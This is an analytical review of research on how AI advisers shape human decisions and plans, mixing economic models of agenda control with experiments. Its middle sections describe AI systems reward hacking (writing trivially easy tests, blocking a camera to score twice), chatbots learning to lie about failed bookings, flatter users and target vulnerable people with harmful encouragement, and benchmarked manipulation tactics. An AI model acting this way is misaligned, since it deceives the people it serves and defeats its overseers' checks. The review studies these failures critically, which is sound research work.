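A proposer may need only one round of voting if the alternative is bad enough. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) consider an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that residents accept or reject in a referendum. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. The official wants to spend as much as possible, knows what the voters want, and is the only one who can make a proposal. Everyone votes, and each voter likes a budget less the further it is above or below her ideal.

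The official does best by proposing the largest budget that at least half the voters consider no worse than the fallback. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $6 million, she will accept up to $14 million, because that is just as far from her ideal. If the fallback is zero, she will accept up to $20 million. Voters may therefore end up with a budget closer to what they want if the law lets the official raise some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal would then still leave some money to spend.

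Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to accept. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a replacement cheaper than the one that wins approval. They also suggested testing the model in Oregon, where the fallback for a school district's budget depended on a figure from 1916. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a low 1916 figure will spend more.

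A memo can present a choice in the same way. If it compares a new $20 million foundry only with keeping a failing one, the company head might approve the new foundry even though she would have preferred a $10 million refurbishment. The highway department's legal monopoly on proposals prevents voters from considering a cheaper bridge, but the company head can get a cheaper option within a minute if she thinks to ask for it. The memo's writer therefore has less power than the department, but that power is harder to notice.

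### The right to decide and the information to decide with

Company leaders have long approved proposals they can't fully check. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate consider several projects that look alike at first, at least one of which would be disastrous. The boss can always overrule the subordinate. But if he knows what the projects are worth and she doesn't, she does best to approve his choice, because picking a different project blindly could lead to disaster.

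Suppose the boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Before the cost of her own research, she can expect to gain

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

If a busy boss has E = 0.2 and her well-informed subordinate has e = 0.9, she chooses the project 20 per cent of the time, he in effect chooses it 72 per cent of the time, and 8 per cent of the time neither knows enough to go ahead. She keeps the full right to decide throughout. With α = 0.8, her expected gain is about 0.78B, compared with 0.2B if she relied only on her own research. A loss of real authority therefore isn't always a reason to dismiss the adviser.

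The formula also shows that a better adviser gives her less reason to check. Raising E from 0 to 1 would increase her expected gain by B(1 − αe). With α still at 0.8, this is 0.6B if the subordinate is informed half the time, but only 0.28B if he is informed 90 per cent of the time. A sensible boss will then do less research of her own. A boss with too many projects to oversee also has little time to learn about each one, so she approves more proposals that are not the best for her.

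Aghion and Tirole note that firms have traditionally kept long-term investment decisions at headquarters, since a division manager's favourite project may harm other divisions or future managers. Barak and Edelman's division of work similarly leaves strategy to people. But people can have the right to choose a strategy and still lack the information to choose it well. The head of the pump maker gets most of that information from the memos, so she has formal authority over her plan but perhaps not much real authority.

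In the model, a boss who investigates everything discourages her subordinate from looking for projects, because he expects her to overrule him. This gives her a reason to investigate less. The head of the pump company has no such reason to avoid checking an AI system's memos, but she has to find the time and an independent source to check them against.

### Drift without a proposer's aims

In all these models, the proposer wants something. The flying-club members wanted certain aircraft, Romer and Rosenthal's official wants a larger budget, and Aghion and Tirole's subordinate may want an easier project or a better career. A system that writes memos may have no preference about the company's future, but the company can still end up with a plan that nobody chose.

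A hypothetical firm spends 40 per cent of its budget on long-run research. Each month its managers read several memos from an AI system and act on the one they rate highest. That memo always recommends moving one percentage point of the budget from research to a project with visible results, such as a faster assembly line. It is more convincing because the managers can check what an assembly line will save, whereas the research may not produce anything for ten years. After 36 months, 4 per cent of the budget is left for research.

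Nobody proposed cutting research to 4 per cent, and the system had no incentive to bring that about, since it gained nothing from the total change. Each step looked small, but each one-point cut took a larger share of the remaining research budget than the one before. The first cut reduced the budget by 2.5 per cent and the last by 20 per cent.

Ordinary mistakes would do much less damage. If each month's one-point move were equally likely to go in either direction, many would cancel out. The typical drift over n months is about √n points, or 6 points over 36 months, so research would probably end up between 34 and 46 per cent of the budget. The chance that all 36 moves would reduce research's share is about one in 69 billion.

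A lean doesn't have to be this extreme to matter. Suppose that a move goes against research with probability p, where p is more than one half. The average loss after n months is then

n(2p − 1) points.

If p is 0.6, research loses 0.2 points a month on average, or about 7 points in three years, only slightly more than the typical random drift of 6. After ten years the average loss is 24 points, while the random drift is typically 11. This is because the effect of a consistent bias grows in proportion to time, while random drift grows only with the square root of time. An adviser that makes frequent mistakes in both directions may therefore do less harm to a long-term plan than a more accurate one whose small errors all point the same way.

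The example leaves out the people who would object. A real research director would probably complain long before the third year, and managers might notice the laboratories emptying. The drift also depends on the managers judging each project separately. If they firmly wanted 40 per cent for research and compared every proposal with that figure, they would turn down the first memo.

Managers can make that comparison in a yearly review of the whole plan. After twelve months, research has fallen to 28 per cent, and managers who look at the original target can restore it to 40. If they do this every year, the share never falls below 28 per cent, however long the monthly shifts continue. The review works like the parliamentary rule that puts the present plan into the final vote, because both let people compare the result of many small steps with the starting point.

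This protection fails if the managers compare the budget only with last year's. They may accept 28 per cent as normal, then 16 per cent, and still end up at 4 per cent. Giving back half of each year's loss only slows the decline, since research would still be down to 22 per cent after the third review. The review may also repeat the same bias if the same system prepares it and counts only projects with visible results as successes. By the time the managers restore the money, the researchers may have found other jobs.

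Making the review more radical doesn't necessarily help. Romer and Rosenthal discuss proposed American legislation that would have made government programmes justify their whole budgets from zero every five years. They warn that this could increase the agencies' power, because legislators with too many programmes to review might approve whatever an agency asked for rather than leave a useful programme with nothing. A company could have the same trouble if its board had one afternoon to choose between accepting a complete AI-written budget and starting the year without one.

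### Choices without settled preferences

The yearly review works because the firm has a target to return to. For some choices, people don't yet know what they want, and Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI advice is most troubling there. Ji draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions, such as choosing a direction in life, which change the person who makes them and are hard to reverse. She used the word opting for cases where someone faces such a choice as their own, aware of the life they are giving up. In converting, pressure moves someone into a new outlook without a real choice. In drifting, someone commits themselves through a series of small steps without realising it.

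Ji adds an argument from the philosopher L. A. Paul that some experiences change what a person values, so nobody can fully judge them in advance. A student can get an estimate of her chances of becoming a doctor, but she can't learn from it what being a doctor will come to mean to her. This is a problem for an adviser meant to serve her preferences, because the relevant preferences don't exist yet and the advice may help form them. Ji says AI can make this deep uncertainty look like an ordinary one by attaching a score or recommendation to it. The student still appears to be choosing, but she may be drifting or converting instead.

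One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract, and sent him to meet an agent who never came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversations and took them to the company's office in Hangzhou. This is mostly a case of false information, which people already recognise as a fault in chatbots. Ji's other example fits the argument better because it doesn't depend on a lie. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs that the degree was supposed to lead to. But a human careers adviser might have recommended the same degree for the same reason.

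An obvious objection is that people have never formed their ambitions alone. Parents, teachers and consultants all shape plans, and a parent who has decided that a child will be a lawyer can leave the child little choice. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable and sees the danger in what the paper calls "algorithmic compression". Ambitions normally develop slowly, through experiments, disappointments and conflicting advice, but an AI system can turn a half-formed wish into a complete and convincing plan before the person has tried any of it. Ji thinks this is most dangerous for people who have few other sources of guidance and would struggle to recover from a mistake.

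This difference is plausible, but Ji supports it with philosophy and examples, not measurements. A system that produces a finished career plan in a minute can produce five others just as quickly, including some that the person's family would never suggest. Only evidence can show whether people look at the other five, and trials of AI advice have begun to test whether the options a system lists change what people plan. The answer may also depend on who else a person can ask. A student with two parents, a tutor and a careers office can compare the system's advice with theirs, whereas the guard had hardly anyone else who would discuss his poems at length. He had more to gain from the chatbot than the student, and less chance of finding out that it was wrong.

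## What AI systems trained on immediate reward learn to do

Training may not produce the behaviour that theory predicts. Since 2020, researchers have therefore built small artificial settings where influence or cheating increases reward, trained AI systems in them and checked what the systems learned.

### A game against one's past self

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting its users better or by changing them into people who are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning system would learn to do the second. In their terms, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise its score. The incentive is hidden if the system would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training, and revealed if it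 would.

In these terms, a short reward horizon only hides the incentive to win a reader's trust in order to earn better marks later. Krueger and colleagues asked whether an incentive like this stays hidden when developers keep the reward the same but change another part of the training.

They built a very simple test from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Here a single learner plays every round against its own previous move, for these rewards:

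| | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | ½ | −½ |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, while one that always defects averages −½. Cooperating still counts as failing the test, because the designers want a learner that maximises only the current round's reward.

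Simple learners almost always passed. Each was a single number that set the chance of defecting, and after every round the algorithm adjusted that number using only that round's reward. Cooperating lowered the reward immediately, but the extra point it earned came a round later, and the algorithm credited that point to whatever the learner did in the later round.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that chooses among learners. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, compares their latest rewards at regular intervals, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards in the table stayed the same, and each learner still adjusted itself one round at a time, but large groups often ended up cooperating.

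Some learners in a group may, by chance, mostly cooperate. They earn about 0 a round while the defectors earn about −½, so the outer loop keeps copying the cooperators even though each learner's own training pushes it towards defecting. This can happen even if the outer loop compares rewards from a single round, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is receiving the extra point. Failures were more common when groups were larger, and so more likely to contain an unusual cooperator, and when the outer loop compared learners more often.

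This is selection among versions on a small scale. A vendor that compares two versions of its advisor once a year applies far weaker selection than an outer loop that compares a thousand learners every few rounds. The experiment shows that selection can undo the short horizon that comes from training on immediate reward, but measuring how much this happens at real companies would require their records.

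Q-learning failed even without an outer loop. It keeps a running average of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. Krueger and colleagues gave it no credit for later rounds, so it should have learned to defect, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. This happened because its own habits determined which situations it learned from. When it switched to defecting, it gained half a point in the first round and lost half a point in each round after that. The average for defecting soon fell to the level of the average for cooperating, and it switched back.

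This failure occurred in only 10 of 30 runs overall, and only when Krueger and colleagues gave the learner an invented memory of a bad round and started it off as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise it always learned to defect. Still, a chatbot that a developer retrains on its own conversations also learns from situations it helped to create, so it is worth checking for the same failure there.

### Moving learners between environments

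Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. They ran as many copies of the game as there were learners, and after each round they moved every learner to a different copy. A learner that cooperated now left the extra point to the next learner, so cooperating no longer helped it survive the selection. Cooperation fell almost to the level of the simple learners, and Q-learning never settled into cooperating. The main exception was small groups with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

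They also tried the remedy in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article raised their interest in its topic, and people used the service more if they liked the article at the top of the page. A small neural network learned to predict what each user would click. In 20 trials, an outer loop that repeatedly picked the most accurate of 20 recommenders produced good predictions sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted people's interests more. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

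Krueger and colleagues built these changes in users into the simulation, so it does not show that news services change people. It does suggest that selecting recommenders only for accuracy can increase any such change. The effect appeared only among fairly accurate recommenders. Below about 60 per cent accuracy, the audience changed less with the outer loop than with ordinary training.

Context swapping did not work here. The copies of the service started with the same users but drifted apart, so what suited one audience might not suit the next. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and made no clear difference to the drift when there was one. A vendor could imitate the method by randomly switching its customers between two advisors every day, so that neither advisor gained from the habits it had built up. But companies probably differ even more than those audiences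 did, and an advisor is more useful to a company when it knows the company's history.

### Training that rewards foresight without outcomes

Barak and Edelman's coding system, which writes a faulty test to make its own later work easier, was a thought experiment. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since run a similar experiment. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the training method the paper is named after, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, a system takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

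Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action so as to maximise the expected total of its present and later rewards. For an action a₁ in situation s₁, that total is

r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …, up to the last step,

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's opinion:

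rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + rᴬ(s₁, a₁).

The first part, rᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. If the pump company used MONA, rᴵ might be a mark for a memo's accuracy and rᴬ a mark for how much the head expects it to improve the ten-year plan. The system can then learn to take actions that help years later, but only if she can see in advance why they would.

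Theorem 3.1 in the paper states the difference precisely in terms of control incentives. A system has a control incentive on something if it could earn more reward by controlling that thing directly. In a causal diagram, this means that a path runs from the action through that thing to a reward counted for that action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the system has a control incentive on the immediate result of its action and on every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it has one only on the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval for that action, because no path runs from later situations to a reward counted for the action.

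In the coding experiment, a version of Google's Gemini model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the difficult cases. The reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, this final reward also counted towards the test-writing step, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on a separate, thorough set. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

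The comparison is fairly clean, since both methods used the same rewards and Farquhar and colleagues ran each ten times. It is also somewhat artificial, because the model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

In the other experiment, a system on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but the system could block the camera and then score twice. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it did the task properly, and it cheated more often as the horizon grew. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the system needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, at some horizons the system performed well without cheating.

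Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the figures for the neural-network version of this experiment from the original team's released results, without repeating the full training. The system cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training. After MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. The approval in those runs was perfect because it came from a policy known to behave well. Heath therefore tried replacing it with approval that a simple model had learned from examples. In the best run, the system never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

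These trials were small. Most were run once, and none had more than 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The absence of cheating may therefore mean only that the system had learned too little, and longer training could produce either better work or more cheating.

### What MONA leaves to the approver

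Farquhar and colleagues concede that the system may still gain by influencing the person who approves its actions. Under the theorem, the system has an incentive to control approval for its current action, so a convincing but mistaken memo can still earn a high mark. The system can also still learn faults that take a single step, including sycophancy and, in the coding experiment, writing programs that look up the expected answer to each test.

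This is a large concession for long-term plans. MONA is meant to replace the hard problem of spotting a bad multi-step plan with the easier one of spotting a bad step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. A developer can do this with a program by dividing it into functions, but dividing a strategy into forty memos doesn't make any of them easier to judge.

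When Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from actual outcomes in another experiment, the multi-step problem returned. This result also bears on proposals to collect ratings in hindsight. Approval has to come from a judgement of whether the plan makes sense, and such judgements are often poor when the plan is a strategy.

MONA may also reduce performance somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in theory, it does at least as well as the expert whose judgement supplies the approval. But it would probably not learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. Barak and Edelman would presumably accept that limitation, since their AI advisor must also explain its suggestions in terms that people understand. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the day, because developers could still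 detect and correct those systems' cheating. They also say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step cheating, but that a system might still cheat by accident or because of habits from other training.

### Training on the ratings of simulated users

No one's opinions could change in the games, the coding experiment or the grid. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a setup closer to ordinary chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

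How far the results apply to short-horizon systems depends on how much each reward covered. Williams and colleagues pooled the ratings from a whole conversation, which can give an early reply credit for the ratings of later ones. But the conversations were very short:

| Setting | Chatbot replies | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | To encourage harmful habits in users who wanted permission |
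| Political questions | 1 | To agree with users, even on extreme views |
| Booking a trip or event | 2 | To hide a failed booking or talk users out of it |
| Advice on a risky activity | 2 | To play down the risks, so that users were more likely to try it |

In the first two settings, the whole reward was one rating of one reply, which is the shortest horizon training can have. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training. This agrees with the theoretical point that a one-step horizon leaves an incentive to please whoever gives the rating. In the other two settings, a first reply could earn credit by improving the rating of the second, so those settings do not test the shortest horizon.

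Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps in exploratory experiments. Harm was not much higher than with one or two steps, but the training was unstable, and they suspect that their method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon. The results therefore don't show whether a short horizon made the chatbot safer.

The best-known finding comes from the one-reply therapy setting, where only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could see notes about each user, which might describe someone as easily convinced. Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. Harmful replies to so few people would barely change an average over all users. The trained chatbot also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy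 and toxicity.

The chatbot could learn whom to target even when the notes did not mention vulnerability. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. When there were no notes and a user's first message revealed little, chatbots trained on one reply struggled to tell the groups apart, but those trained on two replies could do so. A longer conversation can therefore help a system find out whom to influence, even if the influence itself does not require one.

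The booking setting is the closest to planning. The booking tool always failed, but the user could not see this and the chatbot got low ratings when it admitted the failure, so it often claimed that the booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot lied less often but learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user might then give up a planned trip because the chatbot was avoiding a low rating.

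In the therapy and political settings, training mostly rewarded the chatbot for satisfying wishes that users already had. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" partly because other terms suggest deeper and more lasting changes in people. If a chatbot tells someone who already wants to keep gambling that it is a good idea, the person may not want anything new as a result. The encouragement could still affect a long-term plan by removing a doubt that would have led the person to change the plan.

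### Larger models and real users

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings to find out which models are most at risk. They trained 11 chatbots on the ratings of simulated users, half of them vulnerable, and measured how much more harmful the replies to vulnerable users became. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84), but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72).

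To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting in stages until it resembled the therapy one. When they told the chatbots that they were therapists, the link between model size and harm disappeared. When they also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern came close to that of the therapy setting. Larger models seem to be better both at responding to a clear warning that someone is vulnerable and at noticing from a person's tone that they want reassurance. A question from the pump company's head would come without a warning, but her wording might reveal which factory site she already prefers.

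In the therapy setting, two medium-sized models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots, so size was not what protected users. The ratings did not force any model to do harm, because harmless replies, such as asking the user a question, could also score well. Eshuijs and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and leave open whether the pattern holds for the leading models or with feedback from real people.

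*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the hearts that people can attach to individual replies from its assistant. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, a version trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7 per cent more of them than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28 per cent more.

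The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. When training weighted hearts too heavily, it also began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye brought about the moment when they give one. This is a fairly trivial form of influence within a single reply.

The choice of hearts is more relevant to long-term effects. Han and colleagues picked them partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant one to two weeks later. Training did not reward the system when people returned, so its reward horizon was still one reply. But because the developers considered later use when choosing the reward, a system trained on it may learn whatever features of a reply are associated with people coming back. The link is only a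 correlation, so more hearts may not bring more people back.

### What simulated users leave out

The live test involved real people, but it counted hearts and did not measure changes in their plans. The simulated users' problems and opinions came from a written description that also specified what the model playing the user should reward. Williams and colleagues wrote the weakness into the description themselves to see whether the model would learn to exploit it during training. Their results don't measure how many real people share that weakness, although the 2 per cent finding means that the number need not be large for this to happen.

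It also matters which model simulates the user. Eshuijs and colleagues found that their simulated user's ratings agreed poorly with a second model's. Williams and colleagues report that, in the risky-advice setting, the trained chatbot made simulated users much more likely to try the activity. But GPT-4o-mini estimated that likelihood, so the increase is a language model's guess about how people respond to advice. Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on real people, partly for ethical reasons. They point instead to an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on ratings led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions.

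These experiments did not cover several kinds of influence on a plan. The judges looked for encouragement, lies and flattery, which are visible in the reply, but not for options that every reply left out. The conversations, with only one or two replies, were also too short for anyone to become dependent on the chatbot or to discover years later that its advice was bad.

A simulated company head also has no plan that she would have made without the system, so researchers have no baseline for measuring the system's influence. A researcher could have a language model play her and find that it rates memos higher when they don't mention selling the company. That finding would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the real company head would have thought of selling on her own, or whether her sales director would have suggested it.

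## Laboratory experiments on selective framing

Experiments with real people can provide the baseline that simulated users lack. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system, the group without it shows roughly what the other group would have thought on its own. Any difference between the groups is influence in the sense defined earlier. Most of these experiments last one short session, and in many the researchers chose the AI's slant themselves.

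### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early large language model, whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media is good and to the other that it is bad. To produce a strong bias, the researchers had to repeat the instruction throughout the text, because the model otherwise tended to follow the writer's own opinion.

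People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group, who wrote alone, to argue in their posts that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey later in the same session, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Over the whole answer scale, the two assistants shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which are small effects. A randomly chosen person from the favourable group would have a more favourable opinion than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the assistant had no effect.

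Laziness explains only part of this. On average, people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and about a quarter of people accepted none at all. Posts by people who took four to six minutes still leaned towards the assistant's side, though only about half as much as those by the fastest writers. Few people noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30 per cent of those who disagreed.

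The posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, so Jakesch and colleagues doubt that good arguments gradually won people over. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for another explanation by replaying writing sessions to 19 people and interviewing them about each step. A suggestion often arrived before the writer had worked out what to say. The writer then switched from looking for ideas to judging the suggestion, and built on it if it seemed right. People felt in full control because they could edit every word.

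Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions and found that topics in the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after allowing for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this link may run the other way, because the assistant continues what a person has typed, so someone who was already going to write about teenage mental health will get suggestions about it. But the interviews describe a form of agenda-setting that the voting models leave out, in which the assistant strongly influenced which ideas writers considered, even though they could reject any idea they saw.

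A larger experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, covered political questions, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the views of about 2,500 participants moved roughly half a point towards the AI assistant's position on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept its text.

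Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes, and that biased suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the biased view themselves, which is known to change attitudes. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the shift among people who accepted none of the suggested text, unless reading a suggestion is enough to change what they go on to write, as the interviews suggest. Such an effect might also explain why the warnings failed, because a writer who knows the suggestions lean one way still doesn't know which ideas she would have had without them.

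### Summaries that change the emphasis

The pump company's head reads her memos rather than writing them with an assistant, so studies of AI summaries are closer to her case. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that stressed either benefits or harms.

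Reading a summary that stressed benefits moved people's attitudes towards the summary's side by 0.25 standard deviations compared with seeing no summary, and reading one that stressed harms moved them by 0.27. People's intentions changed less. The summaries about harms changed intentions by 0.21 standard deviations and support for related policies by 0.23, but the effects of the summaries about benefits, 0.09 and 0.04, were too small to distinguish from chance. The summaries about benefits changed attitudes most among people who knew little about the topic.

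Comparison with a control group that saw no summary doesn't show whether readers responded to the slant or to the information, since a balanced summary might also have changed some minds. The comparison of summary positions on the page is better controlled because only the order differs. Moving a summary about harms from the middle to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations, with no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Order alone seems to have a weak influence when readers can see the rest of the page.

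*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much slant models add to summaries when nobody asks for any, whereas Xu and colleagues chose the slant of each summary. Four small or older models summarised 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. In one review, a customer praised a tablet as fun, light and sometimes very fast, but returned it for lack of storage. GPT-3.5's summary contained nothing false, but it kept most of the complaints and dropped much of the praise, and the label changed from neutral to negative.

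The average rate of such changes was about 22 per cent. It rose to 26 per cent in the published version, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, which covered more models. Some of these changes may be labelling errors in borderline cases. The rate also leaves out the direction of the changes, which matters more for a long-term plan. Adding up the earlier version's figures for product reviews by direction gives this:

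| Model | Summary less favourable than the review | Summary more favourable than the review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Someone who read hundreds of GPT-3.5's summaries would get many wrong impressions of individual products but a fairly accurate impression of products in general. Phi-3-mini's summaries would leave the same reader with too low an opinion of products in general, because their errors consistently lean negative rather than varying at random. A consistent lean also emptied the research budget in the earlier example.

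The published version of the study, UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, also reports a test in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the originals. However, the researchers deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the study, that reversal occurred in only 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of product summaries. The test therefore measures how rare and severe distortions affect hypothetical purchases of inexpensive products.

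Telling a model to avoid bias did not reliably help. When Alessa and colleagues instructed Llama-3-8B to be mindful of framing and cover the whole text, the share of its product review summaries that changed the review's framing rose slightly, from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent. The share that gave too much weight to the start of the review rose from 7 to 23 per cent.

Some commercial summaries are consistently slanted. *Soft Deception by Design*, an analysis of hotel reviews, found that AI summaries made hotels sound better than the reviews did, most of all for hotels with low ratings and few reviews. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) explains how such a slant can arise unintentionally on Amazon. A summary picks out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews get extra weight because they resemble one another more than honest ones do. After Amazon introduced the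 summaries, the sales ranks of sellers who manipulated reviews improved more than those of their competitors. Sales ranks reflect real purchases, but the sellers weren't randomly assigned, so something else may have helped them.

The same thing could happen in a memo that summarises the trade press. If thirty magazines repeat one story about a successful merger, a system that looks for common themes may count it as thirty pieces of evidence.

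Ordinary training can also make AI systems lean towards taking no side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took neither side was 69 per cent higher among people who relied heavily on an AI system than among those who had none. The comparison covered only about 70 essays, and the heavy users may already have cared less about the question. But for a company that has to choose a factory site, an AI system that balances every option could be as unhelpful as one that is biased towards a particular site.

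### What a manipulation benchmark measures

A system could also slant its advice because someone has given it a reason to. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, 200 of them about life planning, such as choices about personal development with uncertain long-term benefits. In each scenario, a hidden instruction sets the model's main objective, and the model advises a user over four turns. A language model judge scores each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative tactics, such as inventing facts, creating false urgency and flattery.

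Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. Life planning was one of the three highest-scoring scenario types. Flattering feedback was among the most frequent tactics, and flat denial of facts never occurred. More capable models tended to score higher, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative.

The models got their objective from a hidden instruction, so these scores show how they behave under such an instruction, not how often they manipulate people in ordinary use. The scores also don't measure influence on people, because GPT-4o played every user. This simulated user yielded more to the models with higher scores, but real people might not. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated participants with the real people they represented. On some topics, the wording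 of a statement changed how far the simulated participants' beliefs moved, but the real participants' beliefs moved about equally far under either wording.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

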